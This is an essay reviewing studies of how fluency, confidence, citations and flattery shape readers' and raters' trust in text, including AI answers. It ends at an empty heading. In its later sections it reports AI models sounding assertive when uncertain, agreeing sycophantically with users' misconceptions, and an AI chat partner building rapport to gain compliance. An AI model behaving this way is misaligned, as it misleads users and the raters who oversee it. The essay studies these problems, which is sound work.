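Fluent prose was a fairly good sign of knowledge as long as it took time and skill to write. The economist Michael Spence described in 1973 how the effort a signal requires makes it believable. If sending the signal is easier for capable people than for others, the capable will send more of it, and readers can infer ability from it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. It gives way to a pooling equilibrium when anyone can send the signal with almost no effort, because everyone then does and readers can no longer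 tell the groups apart.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found evidence of this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Applicants for coding work send a written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to see how long the applicant had spent on the proposal.

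Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, a substantial advantage when prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the people they hired would finish the work. Among proposals that applicants wrote with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

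Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In this simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These figures come from an economic model fitted to data from before language models, so they don't measure what happened on the site.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same site responded after it launched the AI tool in April 2023. They analyzed more than five million applications and measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job advertisement. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 percent, and the drop began within the first month. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so tailored letters lost value even when applicants had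 written them without it.

Experienced employers adjusted the most. Employers overall also began relying more on applicants' reputation scores, which reflect past reviews and are harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs over about five months, so the losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation remain a projection.

A letter can be closely tailored to a job and still read badly, but tailoring and fluency both used to take time and skill, and a language model supplies both with little effort. The employers' response also suggests that, outside the laboratory, people can stop relying on a cue. But employers are better placed to do so than raters because they see how the people they hire perform.

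### How much fluent text should count now

Applicants who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool, so the letters of stronger and weaker writers became more alike. Readers should adjust for this according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

Suppose a reader is 70 percent sure that a source is competent before reading anything by it. Suppose also that 90 percent of competent sources write fluently, as do 30 percent of incompetent ones. Out of 1,000 such sources, 700 are competent and 630 of those write fluently, while 90 of the 300 incompetent ones do. Since 630 of the 720 fluent sources are competent, the reader should become 87.5 percent sure of the source's competence after seeing fluent text.

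Now suppose that cheap generated text raises the two shares to 98 and 93 percent.

| Out of 1,000 sources | When good prose was costly (90% and 30%) | When good prose is cheap (98% and 93%) |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and fluent | 630 | 686 |
| Incompetent and fluent | 90 | 279 |
| Chance that a fluent source is competent | 87.5% | 71.1% |
| Chance that a clumsy source is competent | 25% | 40% |

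The strength of fluency as evidence of competence depends on the ratio between the share of competent sources that write fluently and the share of incompetent sources that do. That ratio was 90 to 30, or 3, and has fallen to 98 to 93, or about 1.05. Fluent text used to triple the odds that a source was competent, and now hardly changes them. A reader who was 70 percent confident that a source was competent should now be about 71 percent confident after seeing fluent text.

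A reader who keeps using the old ratio will overtrust fluent sources, because they will still be 87.5 percent sure that one is competent when the real figure is just over 70 percent. They will also be too harsh on clumsy sources, giving each a 25 percent chance of being competent when the real figure is 40 percent. This is unfair to people who know their subject but write poorly or in a second language.

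The example also applies to a single chatbot if its answers replace the sources. The starting figure should then be how often the chatbot is right on that kind of question, and the two shares become the proportions of its right and wrong answers that are well written. If nearly all the answers in both groups are well written, good prose barely helps a reader tell them apart.

### Testing readers on polished falsehoods

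Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested whether readers can tell true text from false when both are polished. They prepared short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. The false ones contained invented details, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty", but matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. Eighty-one people, none self-described experts in the topics, rated how factual each summary was from 0 to 10.

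Without any label or other aid, readers rated the false text 6.28 on average and the true text 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43), meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this big would still occur about 43 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this a "fluency trap", in which readers substitute polish for truth. One participant did describe judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

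People may rate true and false summaries differently even though the study found no significant difference. Each person rated only one summary without an aid. If the study's three groups were equal in size, about 54 people rated a false summary without an aid and 27 rated a true one. By a rough calculation, the real difference could be anywhere from true summaries scoring 1.6 points lower than false ones to scoring 0.6 points higher. The result is evidence against a large advantage for true summaries, but a small one remains possible. A study of this size would miss a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5) more than four times in ten.

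The true summary in this comparison also differed in topic from the false ones. It was about quantum computing, which readers may have found harder to believe than silk or matcha. Because every summary was polished, the study cannot show that polish misled people. Readers who knew nothing about ancient silk production might have done just as badly with clumsy text.

Readers did better when a summary had a sidebar showing how many of its claims had verified support, a measure the researchers call provenance density. With the sidebar, true text scored 8.08 and false text 3.93. But the researchers had set the sidebar by hand so that it was always correct. Their automatic version, tested on 200 AI answers, scored 0.535 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection of false answers.

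To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would need a right and a wrong version of each answer, each written in both smooth and laboured prose. All the versions would have to sound equally certain, because certainty is a separate cue. If smooth prose raised ratings of right and wrong versions equally, it would be shifting readers' criterion, making them more willing to accept any answer. If it raised ratings of the wrong versions more, it would also be making errors harder to spot. Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment used part of this design by adding text while keeping the recommendations fixed, but its judges were AI models.

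### News and the habit of believing

In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 918 ratings of short news items from 154 people in four languages. Humans wrote some of the items, and AI models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, wrote the rest. Participants used one slider to rate how genuine or fake an item seemed and another to rate whether a human or a machine had written it. The average ratings for human and AI items did not differ significantly on either slider.

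GPT-4's items seemed the most human, averaging 0.20 on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine). The next lowest average was 0.44. Loth and colleagues describe this as a fluency trap, but they did not measure how fluent the items were. GPT-4o, a later model, scored 0.47, so newer models did not consistently seem more human. The averages may also be unreliable, because there were only 918 ratings for 2,301 items, which left at least 1,383 items unrated.

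Whether a text seems human is also a different question from whether it is true. Raters who work for an AI company already know that a machine wrote the answer, so they won't mistake it for human writing. The more relevant finding is that people who said they were familiar with fake news were somewhat better at judging whether items were genuine (r = 0.29), which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in accuracy. This correlation does not show that practice helps, since people who are already good at the task may also take more interest in fake news.

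According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people normally assume that others are honest and begin to doubt them only when something prompts it, such as an obvious motive to lie or a story that doesn't make sense. This is usually sensible, because most of what people hear is honest. On this view, fluent text could be dangerous because nothing jarring prompts the reader to check it.

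If ease of reading itself adds to belief, very smooth text should be more convincing than ordinary text. If it only avoids raising suspicion, smooth and ordinary text should be equally convincing, and only clumsy text should be less so. Reber and Schwarz's result fits the first account better, since students judged the less legible statements true at about the rate of chance and believed the legible ones more often. Loth and colleagues' study does not help to decide between the accounts, because the researchers did not test what made anyone start doubting. They found only that some participants tended to trust whatever they read and others tended to doubt it.

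A much larger body of evidence is hard to reconcile with a general habit of believing. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 67 articles covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32), so they erred towards scepticism.

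They also separated true from false far better than the readers of Zhang and colleagues' unlabelled summaries, perhaps because false news often contains an implausible claim or comes from a strange source. Their scepticism may come partly from being in an experiment about accuracy, which gives people a reason to doubt. Raters are similarly prompted to doubt, at least when their instructions ask about accuracy, but someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen usually isn't.

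## Confidence and authority: how certainty and source change judgments

The polished answer about ibuprofen was confident and easy to read, and it named a guideline. A rater might have picked it for any of these reasons, so researchers have to vary the cues one at a time to find out which matter.

### Why people believe confident advisers

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's expressed certainty as evidence of knowledge. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisers' forecasts of how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so that, for example, about 70 percent of the stocks they called 70 percent likely to rise did so. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They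 thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment the adviser's confidence also affected their impression of how many forecasts had been right.

Students who enjoyed hard thinking more seemed to like the overconfident adviser more. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found almost the opposite for reflective thinkers, who saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation was fairly certain, so reflective people may treat great confidence about something unpredictable as a sign of less expertise.

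Trusting the more confident of two advisers is often reasonable when a listener knows nothing else about them, because people tend to sound surer of things they know. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that confidence and accuracy often went together in earlier studies where advisers expressed their own confidence, though the link was sometimes weak or absent. But many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate, so they, like scammers, have a reason to sound surer than they are.

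### What happens after a mistake

Confidence can also count against a speaker. In two experiments, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes a case with two witnesses to a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

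MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) explain this as a presumption. Listeners with no other information assume that a confident speaker is likely to be right. Once they can compare a speaker's confidence with the facts, they favour someone who was sure when right and unsure when wrong. On this account, listeners correct the confidence heuristic only if they find out about the speaker's mistakes.

Sah and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, heard an adviser's estimate and could then revise their guess. The fictional advisers were either about 95 percent or about 30 percent confident, and either always right or always wrong in the rounds where the researchers varied accuracy. The researchers measured each adviser's influence as:

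Influence = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |adviser's estimate − first guess|

A score of 0 means ignoring the adviser's estimate, and 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears the adviser say 170 and settles on 165 has moved three-quarters of the way, and scores 0.75.

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each guess. Confident advisers scored higher for credibility than unsure ones when they were right (4.00 against 3.67) but lower when they were wrong (2.23 against 2.84). The adviser's accuracy affected how far people moved their guesses, but confidence made no reliable difference.

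The second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. When participants never found out whether the adviser was right, confident advisers had an influence of 0.93 and unsure ones 0.60, while accuracy made no difference. Another group could trade a lottery ticket for feedback, and a perfect guess earned two tickets. Among these participants, 53 percent of those with an unsure adviser made the trade at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore made people more likely to follow advice and less likely to check it, even when the adviser was wrong every time.

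Raters are mostly in the position of the people who had no feedback, or they can get it only by taking the time to look up a claim. In comparison tasks, they may also not know which model wrote which answer, so finding an error can't make them warier of a particular source, only of confident AI answers in general.

Being busy also makes the correction harder. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults marked down speakers whose confidence did not match their accuracy, but did so less well while doing a second task. Five- and six-year-olds did not use calibration. Ordinary users of AI get good feedback on some tasks, such as when a program fails to run, but someone who takes bad advice about a drug may never connect it with a kidney problem months later.

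### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of whether confident wording hides errors from raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone by adding instructions to the models' input that the raters could not see. In one version, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very knowledgeable. In another, they asked for a cautious, defensive and uncertain response, as if the model did not know the topic. In two more versions, they varied the complexity of the language, asking for either short words suitable for a child or an expert's technical terms.

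Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 resulting outputs. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. Another marked whether each output contained particular kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, contradictions and irrelevant material. The last group rated how assertive and complex the outputs were, and these ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked.

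The people marking errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for each pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes a pair. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out outputs in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by raters | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
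|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters marked fewer errors than the researchers found in every version, and the gap was widest for assertive outputs. They marked about one error for every eleven the researchers found in assertive outputs, about one for every five when the model had no added instruction, and more than one for every two when it was cautious. They also marked more errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious wording may have just made raters more suspicious, which signal detection theory calls a criterion shift. The published rates don't show how many of the raters' marks were false alarms, so it is unclear whether raters also got better at telling errors from correct statements.

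The researchers' sample was small, with 300 outputs spread over five versions, or about 60 each before removing refusals. By a rough calculation, chance could easily explain the difference in the shortfall between assertive and ordinary outputs, but would less easily explain the difference between assertive and cautious ones. The hidden instructions also changed the content of the outputs, not only their style. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own markings were not strictly unbiased.

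In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed raters an output that a model had written for a different request. Raters marked these outputs as factually wrong more often, even though being off topic didn't make the facts less accurate and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed an overall impression and let it influence their answers to narrower questions. If so, an assertive tone could affect judgments of fact by improving that impression and making raters feel less need to look for errors.

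Raters gave little weight to factual accuracy in their overall scores. Refusals lowered scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. More assertive answers also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that raters rewarded the tone itself, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

Later work suggests that comparing answers helps people notice some kinds of deception. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. The assistant gave reasons for its suggestions, some of them deliberately false. When participants ranked responses side by side, they trusted those with false reasons less. When they rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly, and most said they trusted the assistant whatever it wrote. Raters who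 compare answers may therefore have an advantage over users who see only one. But the study measured trust in an assistant's reasoning about headlines, and a wrong fact about a drug may be harder to spot.

### What models know and what readers think they know

A tone of certainty would mislead people less if a model used it only when it was likely to be right. The probabilities that models compute could make this possible. Before answering a multiple-choice question, a model assigns a probability to each option, and researchers treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's internal confidence. Users normally see only the text of the answer, not these probabilities.

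*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared this internal confidence with readers' judgments. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first set of experiments, 122 people each read the models' explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

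Steyvers and colleagues measured how often readers and models assigned higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. They also describe a calibration gap, meaning that readers' estimates were further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' own confidence was.

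Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions that covered a wide range of the models' internal confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 percent of them. A reader who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on easier questions would have been too optimistic, even if they read each explanation sensibly. General optimism cannot explain the readers' low discrimination score, because that score depends only on whether they gave right answers higher estimates than wrong ones. But the choice of questions may have raised the models' discrimination score by spreading their confidence unusually widely.

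In the second set of experiments, another 179 people saw explanations that opened by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The explanations came in three lengths: long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short (34 words), and a bare statement of the answer and the model's certainty. People's confidence closely followed the stated certainty. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

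Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers can use expressions of doubt well when they reflect real differences in reliability.

Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help people answer the questions themselves, because most didn't know enough to give a better one. Lacking that knowledge matters less for a rater than for a student in an exam, because a rater who has two answers and learns that one is probably wrong can prefer the other without knowing the subject.

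### Institutions, experts and the AI label

An answer can seem authoritative because of the organisation that offers the system, an expert role the model plays, the sources it cites or the fact that an AI produced it. Authority had no reliable overall effect in the prize-letter experiments, but they tested shop names and official marks on letters, and the result may not apply to these other sources of authority.

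Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to systems that people reasonably assume speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They considered whether people verify an answer, as well as whether they doubt it or rely on it. A person can try to verify an answer and still miss the error.

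The review found very little direct evidence on the effect of an organisation's name. The 18 studies it lists varied features such as source citations, expressions of uncertainty or politeness, but none varied the organisation or its brand. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured whether people felt sceptical. It is therefore unclear whether a hospital's logo makes patients less likely to question a chatbot, though this is plausible.

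It is reasonable to trust information under an institution's name when its staff have written or checked it, but a chatbot on the institution's website can produce sentences that nobody there has read. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though correct information appeared elsewhere on its site. The case concerned legal responsibility and does not show that the airline's name made the customer more trusting. Blanchard and colleagues point out that advertising a tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its output as checked.

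The evidence on expert personas is also thin. The closest test comes from Hosking and colleagues, who instructed models to use complex language "as if you are an expert". Raters marked about as many factual errors in these outputs as in those written in simple language, while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the expert-style outputs. Technical vocabulary therefore did not clearly hide errors. But raters never saw the instruction, so the study tested the effect of expert-sounding prose. A model that introduces itself as a pharmacist might have a different effect.

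An assistant's claim to have thought carefully can backfire. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, one version of the assistant said it had thought carefully about its answer but gave no reasons. Participants ranked it below versions that gave an explanation, and some said the claim to have "thought long and deeply" made them trust a response less.

The label "AI" probably affects people differently. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who understood AI less were more receptive to it, because they were more likely to see it as magical. In another study they cite, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI as a source but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had written, which suggests that a person can distrust AI in general and still accept a specific answer. When raters compare two AI outputs, the label applies to both,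 so it could make them more or less lenient overall but cannot explain why they prefer one.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations have been easier to study because they vary from one answer to the next. For seven weeks in 2025, members of the public used a website called Search Arena to put questions to two anonymous models with web search, then voted for the response they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 12,000 of these votes with a statistical model in which the chance that response A beats response B is:

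P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + βx))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two models, and x is A's normalised lead in a feature such as the number of citations. The coefficient β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. It was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length.

The researchers then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones 0.273. A one-unit lead in either kind would raise a response's chance of winning against an otherwise equal one from 50 to about 57 percent. Voters appear to have credited irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones.

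Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, so it does not prove that irrelevant citations win votes. A model that retrieves more pages may write fuller answers and also attach more irrelevant links, and voters may have liked the fuller answers. The votes also record what people preferred, which may differ from what they believed.

Responses that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media won slightly more often, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to lose, so voters were not simply favouring sources with an established reputation. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too static for questions about recent events.

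*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports a controlled experiment with somewhat different results. People trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but five raised trust no more than one did. The number of citations accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in trust. People also trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some of them must have noticed the difference. A random link may look obviously wrong, whereas an irrelevant page found by a search engine is usually on roughly the right subject. This could explain why the two studies' results differ, but neither study tested it.

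Unlike a confident tone, citations let a reader check the claim, though a rater who only counts the links doesn't get this benefit. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment in which adding sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while adding explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that sources make checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

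### When deferring makes sense

One argument for deferring to a confident, well-sourced answer is that such answers are usually right and most readers know less than the model. Some evidence supports this. When participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments rejected a model's multiple-choice answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions, so they would have done better by accepting its answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. Overtrust is not the obvious explanation, since people would have done much better by repeating what the models could find alone.

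But this argument supports relying on a model with a good record, whether its answers sound hesitant or confident. Like fluency, confidence adds information only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to show it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The table compares a version whose wording tracks its accuracy with one that sounds confident 90 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

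| | Wording tracks accuracy | Wording does not track accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 76 | 72 |
| Right and hesitant | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong and confident | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 16 | 2 |
| Chance that a confident answer is right | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that a hesitant answer is right | 20% | 80% |

A user who would do worse alone could still reasonably accept every answer from the second version. But when a rater compares two answers from the same model, the model's good record is no reason to prefer either one. Picking the more confident answer helps only if confidently worded answers are more often correct. Likewise, citations help the rater choose only if correct answers are more likely to have them, or if the rater opens the links.

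The available evidence suggests that a model's wording has been a poor guide to its reliability. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge political statements that professional fact-checkers had labelled true or false, and compared the model's internal certainty with how assertive its explanations sounded. To score assertiveness, they trained another model on 800 texts that people had rated, and its scores agreed closely with readers' impressions. Assertiveness was only weakly related to internal certainty, and GPT-4 often explained its verdict assertively even when its certainty was low.

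Ghafouri and colleagues' results help to explain the discrimination gap, because they suggest that ordinary explanations contain few reliable signs of doubt for readers to notice. Readers did respond when Steyvers and colleagues added explicit statements of doubt, so it is less likely that readers in their first experiments did badly because they overlooked such signs. However, political claims are often hard to call true or false, so the mismatch may be smaller on other subjects.

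According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, a witness's confidence is informative only when they first identify a suspect, before anything else influences them. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an officer might tell a hesitant witness that they had clearly made the right choice. The witness could then honestly express high confidence at trial, and the jury could not tell that it came from the officer's approval. Training a model on raters' approval could similarly make its wording more confident without making its answers more accurate.

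The studies of models' wording used systems from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the mismatch may be smaller or larger in newer models. A developer could measure it for any model by asking questions with known answers and comparing how often the model's right and wrong answers sound confident. If the two rates are nearly equal, as in the right-hand column of the table, raters have no reason to favour the model's more confident answers.

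## Familiarity, liking and flattery

Some scammers befriend their targets before asking for anything. When the request comes, the target judges it partly by how they feel about the person making it. AI models often agree with users and praise them, though not as part of a scheme like this, and people tend to like and trust the models that do.

### Shared membership in place of checking

In affinity fraud, the scammer seems familiar by sharing the target's religion, ethnicity or other community, or pretending to. Bernard Madoff, whose fraud reached roughly $50 billion, took much of it from Jewish foundations and organisations. Members of a close community often have sound reasons to trust each other, so someone who hears that a fellow member has invested may assume that the scheme is safe. *Affinity fraud and trust within financial markets* (Blois and Ryan, 2013) describes how a scammer can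 then use this trust to extend the fraud to markets where personal relationships matter much less.

Dearden, Jasperson and Miller (2025), in *Mechanisms of Affinity Fraud Victimization*, asked 1,030 Americans which of two men, Jim or Andrew, they would rather invest with, and 36 percent chose Andrew. Jim was a stockbroker with a finance degree whom the respondents did not know personally, and he expected returns of about 6 percent a year. Andrew was a respected member of their church and a friend of many of their friends, but he had no known qualifications, needed the money quickly and estimated that his trading software would return 50 to 300 percent a year.

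Each extra point on a religiosity scale raised a person's odds of choosing him by about 4 percent, so the odds for the most religious respondents were about 2.3 times those for the least religious. The paper's abstract also lists general trust in people as a factor, but the effect of trust was not statistically significant.

These results do not show how much the shared church mattered, because Andrew also promised far higher returns than Jim, and some people may have picked him for the money. "Your church" also means little to someone who doesn't have one, which could explain the link with religiosity. A cleaner experiment would give everyone Andrew's offer and mention the church to only half.

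### Courtship before the request

A romance scammer has no existing bond to exploit and has to create one. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, interviewed 20 people whom scammers had deceived through fake relationships, most of them begun on dating sites. Sixteen had lost money, in amounts from £300 to £240,000. Whitty divides the scam into seven stages, though not every victim goes through all of them:

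1. The target hopes to find an ideal partner.
2. The scammer presents a profile that seems to fit.
3. The scammer grooms the target with frequent emails and messages, often for months, and draws out private thoughts and insecurities.
4. The scammer asks for money, either starting with a small gift or inventing a sudden crisis.
5. More requests or crises follow.
6. In a few cases, the scammer persuades a victim who has run out of money to perform sexual acts on a webcam, and may use the recording for blackmail.
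7. The victim falls for the same scammer again, or for a new one.

The third stage seems to matter most. One man broke off contact with a supposed girlfriend who asked for money after two weeks. During the interview, it emerged that a second scammer was also deceiving him. He believed this relationship was genuine because the scammer had waited more than a year to ask for money. Another victim sent over £90,000 in one weekend after about a month of grooming.

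Many of the victims checked by asking for proof, but the boarding passes and letters with official logos they received all came from the scammer. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, and the scammer made up a story about an ambassador to explain it. Whitty therefore doubts that the elaboration likelihood model explains these scams well. She prefers cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict and may explain one of them away to relieve it.

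### Small gains as evidence

Crypto-romance scams combine a fake relationship with a fake investment. Scammers call this "pig butchering" because they fatten the victim first, but many researchers avoid the term because they consider it degrading to victims. For *Hello, is this Anna?*, Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 victims and named seven stages: lure, bond, bait, feed, squeeze, cut and encore. During the bond stage, scammers often agreed with the victims' views.

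In the feed stage, the victims first put in $20 to $125 and watched it grow to two to five times that amount on a fake trading platform. Three were able to withdraw money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with 145 scam insiders, most of them trafficked low-level workers, that these early wins often come with real withdrawals. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026), a study of 26 scam manuals, describes the same step.

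A small withdrawal can reassure a cautious victim because the money actually reaches their bank account, whereas a rising balance on a website is only a claim. But a patient scammer would pay out a small sum just as an honest platform would, so a successful withdrawal doesn't show which one the victim is dealing with. Paying out is also cheap for the scammer. Asyalı and colleagues cite an average loss of $155,117 per victim, more than a thousand times the largest first stake in Oak and Shafiq's interviews.

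The gain also makes the scammer look like a good adviser. A victim who might have hesitated to invest for love alone now has an apparent financial reason too. Later, when larger withdrawals fail, the platform's supposed staff offer explanations. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) quotes one victim who was told by customer support that the account "was flagged and needed a deposit to verify my identity".

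Nobody has shown how much the early gains add to the effect of the relationship. Real payouts cannot be essential, because only three of Oak and Shafiq's victims received one. For many people, seeing gains on a screen seems to have been enough. AI users can also come to rely on a system after a run of correct answers, although those answers, unlike the displayed gains, are real and nobody supplied them as bait.

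### Agreement and praise from AI models

Software can build rapport too. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages with two partners for a week. The participants thought both were human, but one was an AI model set up to text like a person. They trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007), and 46 percent complied with its request, compared with 18 percent for the human partner. The study was small, and because both partners were trying to build trust, it does not show how many people would have complied without a week of friendly conversation.

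Chatbots usually build rapport more openly, by being agreeable. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. A user might write, "I've taken ibuprofen with my lisinopril for years and feel fine, so it's safe for me, right?" A sycophantic reply would praise the user for knowing their own body and agree.

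Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often the right response, and they count it as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreement can also be good evidence if it comes from someone who would have objected to a mistake. Suppose a user is right 70 percent of the time, and an assistant agrees with 90 percent of the user's right claims and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Its agreement should raise the user's confidence from 70 to 91 percent. If it instead agrees with 95 percent of the right claims and 85 percent of the wrong ones, its agreement should raise that confidence only to 72 percent.

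An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, often agreed with users when they shouldn't have. They gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a question, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent in Llama 2.

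The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments that Anthropic had collected to train its models. They used GPT-4 to label how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50 to 56 percent, for example. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but people also favoured truthful responses.

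In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For each one, crowdworkers who could not look anything up compared an answer that corrected the user with one that agreed. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

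In the paper, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

Familiarity may increase inappropriate agreement, because a chatbot that knows more about a user has more to agree with. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A conversation with a different person also raised it, so matching the user's identity cannot be the whole explanation. The study did not test whether users trusted the personalised replies more.

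### Liking an answer and believing it

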